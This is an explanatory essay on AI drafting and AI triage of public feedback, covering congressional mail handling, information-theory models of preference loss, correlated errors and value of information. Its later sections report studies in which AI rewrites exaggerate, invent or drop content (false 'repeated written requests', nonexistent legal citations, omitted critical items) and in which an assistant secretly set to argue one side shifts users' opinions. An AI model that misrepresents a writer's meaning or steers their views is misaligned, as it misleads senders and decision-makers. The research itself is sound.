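# Preserving what people want to say when AI writes and AI reads public feedback

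## How public feedback channels work and where AI now sits in them

People tell institutions what they want through letters to legislators, complaints to regulators and ombudsmen, comments on proposed rules, and feedback forms. Several people handle most of these messages before anyone with the power to decide learns of them, and many never reach that person in the sender's own words. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used large language models to write these messages, and institutions have begun to use the models to read them.

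The *preference signal* is the information a message carries about what its sender wants, how strongly, and why. The *channel* is the route from a person's preference to the decision-maker's understanding of it, including the forms, clerks and software along the way. A *drafting AI* turns a person's request or notes into a message. It can produce a clear complaint for someone who could not have written one, or bury that complaint in boilerplate. A *triage AI* classifies, ranks, summarizes or answers incoming messages. It can process every letter in a pile that an intern would have skimmed, but it may drop the one sentence that mattered. Either AI could therefore leave the decision-maker knowing more or less about what people want.

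### The route of one letter

Suppose a woman in a rural county writes to her representative in the US House about a bill that would end funding for a van service. The van takes her brother to dialysis three times a week. The bill would replace it with vouchers for ride-hailing apps, and she explains that the apps have almost no drivers in her county. About forty other people ride the van, most of them over seventy. She adds that her vote will depend on this issue.

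Her message arrives at an office with at most 18 full-time staff, some in Washington and some in the district. Staff check that she is a constituent, normally from her address. This check links a name to the district but can't show that the named person wrote the message, and people who forge public comments exploit that gap. Someone then sorts the message by type, because tour and flag requests, meeting requests, requests for help with a federal agency (which staff call casework) and opinions on legislation all go to different people. Her message is an opinion, but if she had also asked the office to get her brother's rides restored, a caseworker might have taken it, and her view of the bill might have gone uncounted.

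A junior staffer or an intern logs the letter in the office's correspondence database, files it with similar ones and assigns it for a reply, usually to the legislative correspondent, who looks for an approved letter on the same subject. If one exists, the woman gets it after a mostly procedural sign-off. If not, the correspondent drafts one, which the legislative director and chief of staff almost always have to approve. One study found that 42% of members approve new replies themselves and 28% approve the reuse of old ones.

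The last step, the mail report, mostly determines what the member learns. About nine in ten offices compile this summary of incoming correspondence, usually every week. In a 2015 study, 34% of offices listed every issue raised, with the number of contacts on each, while 49% listed only the top issues, most often the top three or five. Only 11% broke the numbers down into for and against, and a quarter included any text written by a constituent. Only half of the offices sent the report to the member, while 78% sent it to the chief of staff.

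So if the woman's letter reaches her representative through the report, it will probably be as part of the count for "medical transport". In most offices, the report would not show which side she was on. Her letter might be quoted, since a few offices told the researchers that they pick out unusual, interesting or important text. Others quote a letter because it represents a large batch, or because a staffer needs advice on how to answer it.

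### The kinds of information in a message

Her opposition to the bill is the easiest part of her letter to record. How much she cares is harder. She says the issue will decide her vote, and the effort she put into the letter is some evidence that she means it. Her reason is that vouchers fail where nobody drives for the apps. A legislator who already knew that most letters opposed the bill could still learn from that reason, and might amend the bill because of it. The personal facts, such as her brother's dialysis and where they live, make the reason concrete and give the office something to check.

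Her letter also gives the number and kind of people affected. She describes some forty riders, mostly elderly, who have not written, so a tally of letters counts only her.

Which of these matter depends on the channel. People file complaints to get a remedy, such as a refund or a corrected credit record, so the personal facts matter much more than the sender's opinion of policy. If the institution misreads a complaint, the sender will often find out, because the remedy is wrong or never comes. Institutions often use feedback forms only as data. They add up the answers, owe nobody a reply, and may never discover that they misunderstood one. A letter to a legislator gets a reply, but a stock reply reveals little about how well anyone understood the letter.

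Complaints and requests for help can also show what people want from government, if someone collects that information. The House is piloting a tool called Case Compass that pools casework so that members can see where federal agencies are failing people. Ken Ward, who directs digital services for the House, described it in testimony published in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026).

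### The channel before AI

Congressional staffing has not grown to match the volume of communications that offices receive. The average House office handled an estimated 12,500 communications a year in the 1970s. By 2020 it received about 65,000 a year in emails alone, and some Senate offices have received more than 25,000 items a week.

Only a minority of this mail is in the sender's own words. Staffers estimate that form emails, which an organization writes and its supporters sign, make up at least two-thirds of what comes in, and the share could be as high as 90%. A form email shows which side the sender is on and that they took the trouble to send it, but the reasons in it are the organization's, so reducing such mail to a tally loses fairly little. Letters like the one about the van lose more, because offices put them through a process built for bulk mail and they come out looking the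 same as everything else.

Most people send nothing. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the same Committee on House Administration hearing about a survey of 1,000 citizens in which at best one in five had contacted their member in the past year. He said the rest stayed silent more from frustration than apathy, because they believe that Congress listens only to organized interests and party activists. The effort also keeps people out. In Britain, mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes institutions as rationing planning objections, consultation responses and letters to representatives through friction, since fewer people take part when the process needs time or expertise.

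Any harm or benefit from AI should be compared with this low baseline. Even a poor AI summary of the van letter could convey more of its content than a tally does.

### AI on the sending side

The best measurement of how much people use AI to draft public feedback comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that handles grievances about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analyzed 687,241 of these complaints, along with corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases, dating from January 2022 to September 2024.

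Their method does not try to decide whether a model wrote any particular complaint. It treats all the complaints from a given period as a mixture of two kinds of text, each with its own typical word frequencies:

P(text) = (1 − α) · P(human text) + α · P(AI text)

The researchers use complaints from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing and generate text with a model as examples of AI writing. They then find the mix of the two that best fits the real complaints. The AI portion of that mix, α, is the share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed. The share of people who used a model could be higher if many of them used it for only part of a complaint.

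Before ChatGPT's release, the method returned an estimate of 1.5%, which must be false positives. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024.

Liang and colleagues also tested the method on blends of genuine old complaints and AI-generated ones, in known proportions. Every estimate was slightly too high, by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points. A blend with 15% AI text scored 17.1%, and one with 17.5% scored 19.4%, so a reading of 17.7% suggests a true share nearer 16%. But the method also misses heavily edited AI text and text from models that imitate human writing very well. This error may be larger than the overestimate, which is why Liang and colleagues suggest treating their figures as a lower bound. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether the flattening after mid-2023 means that adoption had slowed or that newer models had become harder to detect. The data show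 that drafting AI was already common in 2024, but they are more than two years old and can't establish the level in late 2026.

The share settled at 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% in other areas, which is the usual pattern for a new technology. Contrary to that pattern, the share was higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). This is consistent with the idea that AI most helps people who find formal letters hard to write, but the comparison is between places, so we can't tell from it which people in those places used a model. The figures for single states range from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, and part of that spread may be noise from smaller samples.

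A cruder measurement comes from Britain, where a website for freedom-of-information requests gives users a template that begins "Dear" and ends "Yours faithfully". For years, about 94% of requests kept it. *Generative AI and FOI* reports that the figure fell to 92% in 2023, 89% in 2024 and 86% in the first half of 2025, while endings common in chatbot letters became more frequent. Use of "Yours sincerely" rose 210% above its level before ChatGPT. People are probably pasting a chatbot's whole letter over the template. These counts of real behavior are good evidence of a trend, but they don't show the overall share of requests written with AI, because some people will paste AI text into the middle of the template and keep its opening and ending.

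Other figures in circulation are impressions. In *The Slop Gap*, Claudia Davey (2026), who worked in a British member of Parliament's office for 18 months, reports one staffer's estimate that half of all emails to their office contain AI content. The estimate could be right, but it is one person's guess about one inbox, reported second-hand. Davey also cites this year's survey of MPs' staff, who estimate that email has doubled in a year. In the same survey, 64% say they struggle to meet the demands of the job. However, much of the load Davey describes from her own time in the office came from click-to-send campaigns, which don't need a language model.

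Requests and complaints have also risen elsewhere in Britain, and AI's share of the increase is similarly unclear. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that practitioners have told it AI-written requests can be very long and repetitive, and that it can be harder to work out what information the requester wants. It adds that AI "may explain" the rise in requests during 2025. *Generative complaints* collected three years of monthly caseloads from a dozen complaint bodies and found a broad rise, but none of those bodies seems to have formally analyzed how much of it is due to AI, so the evidence for AI's role is still anecdotal. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that in most cases in one dataset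 of service surges, people submitted the AI-generated text by hand, and that the researchers found no autonomous agents at work on government portals.

### AI on the receiving side

Triage AI is furthest along where an institution designed the channel for open public input. Brazil's Senate invites people to submit questions for committee hearings, and it received 46,000 across 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 across 440 hearings in 2024. Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the Committee on House Administration hearing that Brazil's Senate has been adding AI tools to help staff remove duplicates, group similar questions and find those relevant to a committee's work. The city of Boston is deploying a feedback tool that Noveck's students built. Its AI assistant asks residents clarifying questions before staff sort each comment and send it to a department, so AI is involved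 in both writing and reading the comments. Noveck said such projects are easy to start because public comments involve little private information.

Letters to Congress are full of private information, and access to AI is less even there, though general chatbots are widely available. The Washington Post reported in August 2026, in *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, that both chambers had cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and that the House had also cleared Claude. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. By that December, 150 member offices had them, and roughly half of the licenses were in use by the time of the Post's report. McDaniel (2026) reported in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, that Senate offices have chatbots but no authorization for more advanced tools.

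These counts measure only access, and an office with a license may never use AI on its mail. The Post reports, based on more than two dozen interviews, that staff use AI to sort constituent mail, but it doesn't give the number of offices that do.

House rules are one reason to doubt that the practice is uniform. When the Committee on House Administration announced the chamber's AI policy in September 2024, the chief administrative officer said it was meant partly to safeguard sensitive information. Current guidance forbids staff to put constituent information into a chatbot or to use AI to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalize legislation. According to the Post, a staffer may have a chatbot draft a reply but may not tell it who the constituent is. For the van letter, a staffer would first have to remove the woman's name and address and, to be safe, her brother's illness. Doing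 this for a thousand letters a week would be impractical, and it would remove some of the facts that made the letters worth reading. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, a model text that an office can adopt but that has no force as a House rule, specifies that the ban covers health information and case details, and says that AI may not replace human judgment in resolving a constituent's case.

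The other obstacle is technical, because each member's constituent data sits inside one of a few proprietary correspondence systems, which Ward testified that other vendors cannot access. More than 20 developers pitched applications at a congressional hackathon in September 2025, including tools that use AI to detect constituent sentiment and sort messages. Ward proposed a House-controlled data store for each member, which approved tools could read with that member's permission. He expected it to take several years of investment.

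It is unclear how closely offices follow the privacy rule. Most staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined anyone for breaking them. A former senior House aide described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as "a free-for-all". Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, however, requires AI training, forbids uploading constituents' personal information and makes unannounced checks. Both chambers encourage offices to write their own policies, but the Post could not establish how many have done so. An intern or a chatbot might sort the letter about the van, depending on which office receives it, and the woman who wrote it cannot find out which.

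## A model of how preference information is lost

Whoever sorts it, the letter about the van passes through a series of steps, and each step usually works only with what the previous one produced. With AI at both ends, the chain looks like this:

preference → instruction → message → triage output → belief

The woman wants her brother to keep his rides to dialysis. She types an instruction to a drafting AI, perhaps "write to my representative, I'm against the transport bill, my brother needs the van". The AI expands this into a message. At the representative's office, a triage AI turns the message into an output, such as a category, a one-line summary or one more letter in a count. The representative uses many such outputs to form a belief about what people in the county want.

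Different information can be lost at each arrow. The instruction above already omits the forty other riders and the fact that her vote depends on the issue. The drafting AI might tone down her opposition. The triage AI might record the subject of the letter but not the side she took, and the representative might misjudge what a count of thirty letters means. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can be used to add up these losses.

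### Bits and the data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An office that thinks a sender is equally likely to support or oppose a bill has one bit of uncertainty about her side, the same as for a fair coin toss. If her letter settles the question, it has conveyed one bit. *Mutual information* is the size of this reduction in uncertainty, averaged over all the letters that might arrive. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, defines it as

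I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the preference and Y is the message. H(X) is the uncertainty about the preference before anyone reads the message, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the message is independent of the preference, the mutual information is zero.

Now let Z be the triage output. If Z depends on the preference only through the message, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

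By the *data processing inequality*, processing a message cannot add information about the person who sent it. Anyone who has the message could produce the summary from it, so having both gives them no more information about the sender than having the message alone. Removing the message and keeping only the summary cannot, on average, reduce uncertainty about the sender. The same reasoning applies to every arrow in the chain.

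Processing doesn't have to lose information, though. Tulsiani gives the example of a coin that has one of two known biases. The number of heads in a series of tosses is as useful for working out which bias the coin has as the full list of results. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. A count of identical form emails comes close to being one, but not if it also includes the van letter.

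### Two errors in a row

Suppose half of the people writing about a bill support it and half oppose it, and that the drafting AI gets the side wrong in 10% of messages. (The figure is only for illustration.) The mutual information between a person's side and the message is then

I = 1 − h(0.10), where h(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

Since h(0.10) is 0.47, 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit remain. Errors in a tenth of the messages destroy almost half the information because readers don't know which tenth is wrong, so they have to doubt every message somewhat.

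Next, a triage AI reverses 10% of messages, independently of the first system. A message ends up wrong if exactly one of the two systems reverses it, which happens 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). In another 1% of cases, both systems reverse the message, so it comes out right. Since h(0.18) is 0.68, the office receives 0.32 bits. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.15*, from an online communications course at the Technical University of Munich, works through the same chain with error rates of 10% and 20%, which leaves 0.17 bits.

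Better drafting can't make up for poor triage. For a yes-or-no message, a step that reverses 10% of its inputs passes on at most 64% of the information that reaches it, however good the earlier steps are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the general factor, (1 − 2δ)² for an error rate of δ, in its discussion of stronger versions of the inequality. Even with perfect drafting, the office in this example would receive only 0.53 bits.

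These figures assume an ideal reader who knows how often the system makes mistakes. At an error rate of 50% no information survives, but LNTwww shows that an error rate of 80% preserves exactly as much information as one of 20%. A reader who knows that the system usually reverses the answer can correct for it. A representative who assumes a mail report is accurate won't make that correction, and may learn less than the number of bits suggests.

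In real drafting, a model is also more likely to weaken a demand or leave out a reason than to reverse an answer. The inequality covers those losses too, because X can include the strength of a preference and the reasons for it. But the number of bits is then much harder to calculate, and estimating it in a working channel requires separate methods.

### Why the inequality does not show that AI makes things worse

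The inequality compares two points on the same chain, such as a message and its summary. To tell whether AI helps, we have to compare two different chains, one with AI and one without, so the inequality doesn't imply that adding an AI must lose information.

Without AI, the woman might write a rambling letter that readers would misunderstand 20% of the time, and a tired intern might log 20% of letters on the wrong side. The combined error rate would be 32%, and the office would receive about 0.10 bits, less than a third of what it gets through the two AIs above. But AI could do worse than a practised writer and a careful office. If she made her side unclear only 2% of the time and staff misfiled 5% of letters, the office would receive 0.64 bits, and switching to AI would halve that. These rates are invented, but they show why an AI system's error rate means little unless it is compared with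 the error rate of whatever the system replaced.

An AI-drafted letter is often one the sender would not otherwise have written, since most people don't contact their representative. The office learns almost nothing about the views of someone who doesn't write, so even a poor drafting AI adds information if it gets such a person to send a letter.

The inequality also has a condition that a drafting AI can break. The message must depend on the preference only through the instruction. Suppose the AI asks the woman whether anyone else relies on the van, and she tells it about the forty other riders. The message now draws on her answer as well as her instruction, so it can contain more about what she wants than the instruction did. As MIT OpenCourseWare proves, a second source of data never lowers the total information:

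I(X; instruction, answer) ≥ I(X; instruction)

The inequality applies again once the conversation ends, now starting from the whole conversation. The AI could still leave her answer out of the letter.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) describes a benchmark for this ability. In one of its tasks, an assistant summarizes a text for a user whose three preferences about summaries it doesn't know. It may ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and a judge checks after each turn whether its summary fits all three preferences. The user in this test always answers truthfully, but a real person may agree with whatever the question suggests, in which case the answer partly reflects the AI's own idea.

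### Information that a busy reader can use

Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited time and ability. Ten thousand letters contain at least as much information as a one-page summary of them, but a staffer with only an hour may learn far more from the summary.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Their definition has the same form as mutual information:

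I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

The difference is V, the set of methods the reader can use. H_V(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after the reader applies the best method in V to Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could decode it. For an ordinary reader, decrypting the message raises the usable information from about zero to whatever the plain text offers.

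Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Mathematically, the two accounts agree that the inequality holds for mutual information but doesn't have to hold for usable information, which is a different quantity.

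A triage AI could therefore help a representative learn more even while discarding most of the text. It could also reveal patterns that no one reading letters one at a time would notice, such as a cluster of complaints about late vans from a single depot. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the same data can look random or structured depending on how much computing power the observer has. But a summary helps only with what it retains, so if it leaves out the depot, a representative who reads nothing else can't find the pattern in the van complaints.

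### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Representatives usually see totals, so it matters how errors add up across messages. If each message has its own independent chance of going wrong, the errors largely cancel out. Suppose 70% of 10,000 writers oppose a bill, and the two AIs together reverse 18% of the messages at random. The count will show about 63% opposed, give or take a point. This gap doesn't shrink as more messages arrive, because random reversals always pull the count toward an even split, but an office that knows the error rate can correct for it.

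*Correlated error* is a mistake that many messages share. A triage AI might read any praise for the van service as support for the transport bill. It would then count everyone who praised the drivers as a supporter of the bill, even though the bill would end the drivers' jobs. The AI would misread another ten thousand letters in the same way, and the office would become more confident in the wrong answer.

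Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because people who speak to the same interviewer tend to give slightly similar answers. University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* gives a formula that converts a sample with correlated errors into the number of independent responses that would be equally precise. When one system handles all n messages, and the errors in any two of them have correlation r, this *effective sample size* is

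n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two messages, 10,000 messages are equivalent to 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99, independent ones. This is because 10,000 messages form about 50 million pairs, and the small shared errors add up. The margin of error on an evenly split question is therefore about ten percentage points, instead of the roughly one point it would be if all 10,000 messages were independent.

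| Messages received | Worth if r = 0.001 | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 25 |

The effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, however many messages arrive. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for information sources in general and found them "remarkably low".

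Correlations of this size are realistic for human interviewers. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports values from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02. At 0.02, an interviewer who conducts 50 interviews almost doubles the variance of the result. Most interviewers handle too few cases to increase it much more than that, but a triage AI may handle every message an institution receives.

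The closest human precedent may be a study of medical errors in New Zealand hospitals, where 13 reviewers divided all the patient records among themselves because the work required so much expertise. Scott and Davis (2001), in *Estimating Interviewer Effects for Binary Responses*, estimated a correlation of about 0.04 between yes-or-no judgments made by the same reviewer. Because each reviewer read hundreds of records, the variance of the estimated error rate was 29 times what it would have been with independent judgments. A standard calculation that ignored the reviewers gave a factor of only 6.4. Ignoring the reviewers also more than doubled the apparent differences between hospitals, because some of the variation between reviewers was counted as variation between hospitals. Similarly, two congressional offices with different triage AIs could mistake differences between the AIs for differences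 between their districts.

Scott and Davis could detect the problem because they had 13 reviewers to compare. An office with one AI has no other reviewer to compare it with. The AI's shared error acts as a bias that the totals don't reveal. An office where one intern reads all the mail has the same problem, but an intern in another office will probably make different mistakes. If hundreds of offices use the same model, they may all make the same mistakes.

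Using several models helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Neither paper tested how models read letters, and all forecasters tend to be wrong together when an event surprises everyone. Still, the findings are good reasons not to assume that a second model provides an independent check.

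### Why bits are not the same as usefulness

Mutual information counts every reduction in uncertainty equally, whether or not anyone would act on it. Decision theorists therefore use another measure, the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with the information than without it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of this measure to work by the statistician David Blackwell.

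The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the agency running the van service asks for feedback, and one message in a thousand reports a broken wheelchair restraint. A triage AI could label each message by whether the sender supports the transport bill, or by whether the message reports a dangerous fault. If opinion on the bill is evenly split, the first label carries 1 bit of information. The second carries about 0.011 bits, because the answer is almost always no.

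Suppose the opinion label is used only to choose the right stock reply, and a wrong reply costs $5 to correct. Without the label, staff would guess wrong half the time, so the label is worth $2.50 per message. A missed fault leads to injuries that cost $500,000 on average, while an inspection that would prevent them costs $1,000. Inspecting a van after every message would cost more than the injuries, so without the fault label the agency does nothing and loses an average of $500 per message. With the label, it inspects only when a message reports a fault, at an average cost of $1 per message. The fault label is therefore worth $499 per message, about 200 times as much as the opinion label, though it carries about one ninetieth of the information.

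Even an unreliable fault label would be valuable. If it were wrong 10% of the time, the agency would receive about 100 false alarms for each real fault and miss one fault in ten. The label would lose more than three quarters of its 0.011 bits. But inspecting every van it flagged would save about $349 per message, or 70% of the value of a perfect label. A developer who tuned the system to preserve as many bits as possible would drop the fault label long before the opinion label.

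This example compares labels for two different questions, but a label that carries more bits can be worse even when both labels concern the same question. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, adapted here to office mail. Three eighths of the letters need no action, three eighths need a caseworker and a quarter need an inspector. Two triage systems each sort the letters into two equal piles, and the office can send each pile to only one place.

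| System and pile | Need no action | Need a caseworker | Need an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, pile 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| System A, pile 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| System B, pile 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| System B, pile 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

System B conveys 0.66 bits about what a letter needs, and System A only 0.31. With either system, the office does best by sending the first pile to a caseworker and the second to an inspector. Half of all letters then reach someone who can deal with them under System A, but only three eighths do under System B. Much of System B's extra information is about which letters need no action, and knowing that doesn't help the office.

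Blackwell proved that one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a *garbled* version of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first alone, perhaps with added noise. A summary made only from a letter is a garbled version of that letter, so the letter is always at least as good for a reader with unlimited time. Two different summaries of the same letter usually can't be ranked this way. Which one is better depends on the decision, and the people who design a triage system often won't know every decision its output will inform.

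AI systems do drop small details that matter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that store notes about their users. With neutral notes, 4% to 16% of answers left out an item critical to the user's decision. For three of the models, a note describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers raised that rate by 7 to 12 percentage points, although it contained no instruction to leave anything out. The study tested answers to users, not summaries of public feedback, but a triage AI that softened or shortened a complaint in the same way could drop the mention of the broken restraint while keeping nearly every other word.

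## What changes when AI drafts the message

A man who rents from a housing association types two lines into a chatbot: "write to my landlord, damps back in the bedroom, they painted over it last time. my lads chest is bad and im sick of ringing them". The chatbot returns a full page of formal English. He skims it, thinks it sounds better than anything he could have written, and sends it.

The man and his letter are fictional, but researchers and complaint handlers have reported changes of most of these kinds.

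| What he typed | What the letter contains | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Damp is back in the bedroom | "Persistent and worsening damp throughout the property" | Exaggerated |
| They painted over it last time | Nothing | Dropped |
| His son's chest is bad | "Serious health implications for vulnerable occupants" | Made vague |
| He is sick of ringing them | "Despite my repeated written requests" | Made false |
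| Nothing | A reference to section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 | Added |
| Nothing | A demand for compensation, and for repairs within 14 days | Added |
| Nothing | A threat of legal action | Added |

The landlord now has a clear letter that nobody could mistake for a casual grumble, which is an improvement. But the remark about the paint was probably the most useful thing the man typed, because it suggests that water is still getting in and that another coat of paint won't help. He wanted someone to find the leak, but he didn't type that because it seemed obvious. He had never thought of asking for compensation. He may be entitled to it and glad that the chatbot raised it, but the landlord can't tell which parts of the letter came from him.

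### Content the sender never supplied

Organizations that receive complaints have noticed what AI adds. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a guide for these organizations by the law firm CMS, describes multi-page submissions that cite laws and cases that don't exist. Staff have to check the citations, and may struggle to work out what the person is complaining about or what remedy they want. CMS adds that legal threats make recipients defensive, so a problem that an informal conversation could have solved becomes a dispute. The guide shows what can go wrong, but CMS sells advice to the organizations that receive complaints and gives no figures on how often these problems occur.

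Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a subtler change in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A 2025 version of Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked the participant to edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

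When writers used AI, they came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. The writers also seemed 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. The drop in anger could matter for a complaint, since a reader may judge how serious a problem is partly from how angry the sender sounds. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. In a follow-up study, warning people that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

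This study compares AI text with the writer's own paragraph, which may be a poor guide to what the writer thinks. Someone who writes hesitantly may hold a firm view, for example. Writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. However, most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, so at least that change was unwelcome. The stakes were also low, so the paid volunteers may have checked the text less carefully than a man with a wet bedroom might check his letter.

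Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what looks like the opposite effect. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. These 27 chose to rely on the chatbot and may have had weaker opinions to begin with, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one.

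The two results can both be right, because in each study the model supplied whatever the writer left out. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers always gave the model a position, and it argued that position firmly. People writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, and chatbots usually answer open questions by presenting both sides.

A model has less to add when it is given a complete draft, but it can still change the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and leaves the student's conclusion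 without a reason. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% because they replaced first-person passages with impersonal ones. Changing "my lad's chest" to "vulnerable occupants" is the same kind of replacement.

These experiments mostly used small or older models, and the best systems of late 2026 may follow such instructions more faithfully.

### How messages become more alike

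*Homogenization* means that texts by different people become more similar. The best evidence in a public channel comes from Change.org, a petition website that introduced a "write with AI" button in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay as a natural experiment, comparing changes in petitions in the three countries with changes in Australia over the same weeks.

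Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words, or 49%, longer. Petitions posted in the same week and country became 23% more similar on average. Before the tool arrived, the most common verbs in petition titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let", but afterward "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Titles also became less specific. The researchers measured access to the tool rather than use, so these results include petitions by people who ignored it. The effect on petitions that AI wrote is probably larger.

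Some of this similarity is harmless. If every complaint put the address at the top and the request at the bottom, staff would read them faster and lose nothing. The software does harm when it makes the content alike. Suppose that 30% of tenants who complain about damp want compensation, and that only those tenants ask for it. The landlord can then tell from the letters exactly who wants it. Now suppose everyone uses a drafting AI that keeps those demands and adds one to 90% of the other letters. A demand then appears in 93% of letters, but only 32% of the letters with a demand come from tenants who want compensation, barely more than the 30% among all tenants who complain. A landlord who doesn't know about the software will draw the wrong conclusion from most of the letters.

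AI that drafts messages can also push many of them in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine models to improve social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after the rewrite, and kept only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, since an author would probably reject the others. On average, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts on feminism, abortion and other subjects toward "in favor" and posts on atheism toward "against". Models from other companies mostly moved posts in the same directions.

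The scores come from software that compares texts, so some of the shift may reflect a change in style rather than opinion. But when the researchers gave the models an ideological viewpoint to adopt, the scores moved as expected, which suggests that the scores capture opinion. The shift is a correlated error because the letters look like independent opinions but all lean slightly the same way. It would affect legislators who try to judge how strongly people feel, but not those who only count how many people are on each side.

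Rewriting can also remove clues the sender didn't mean to give. *Passive Voice* (2022) analyzed more than 160,000 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), all from before ChatGPT. People who used more passive constructions, such as "I was charged twice", were more likely to dispute the company's offer. The paper's experiments linked the passive to blaming the company. A company could have used this pattern to spot customers whom a standard offer might not satisfy. If a model rewrites everyone's complaints, the grammar reflects how the model writes rather than how each customer does.

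### Influence on the writer's own view

In the cases so far, the text moved away from the writer's opinion, but the opinion stayed the same. Drafting AI can also change the opinion itself. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) drew attention to this with an experiment that asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set up to argue for one side or the other.

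People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Only 11.5% of participants' sentences came entirely from the model, so they were not simply accepting every suggestion. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

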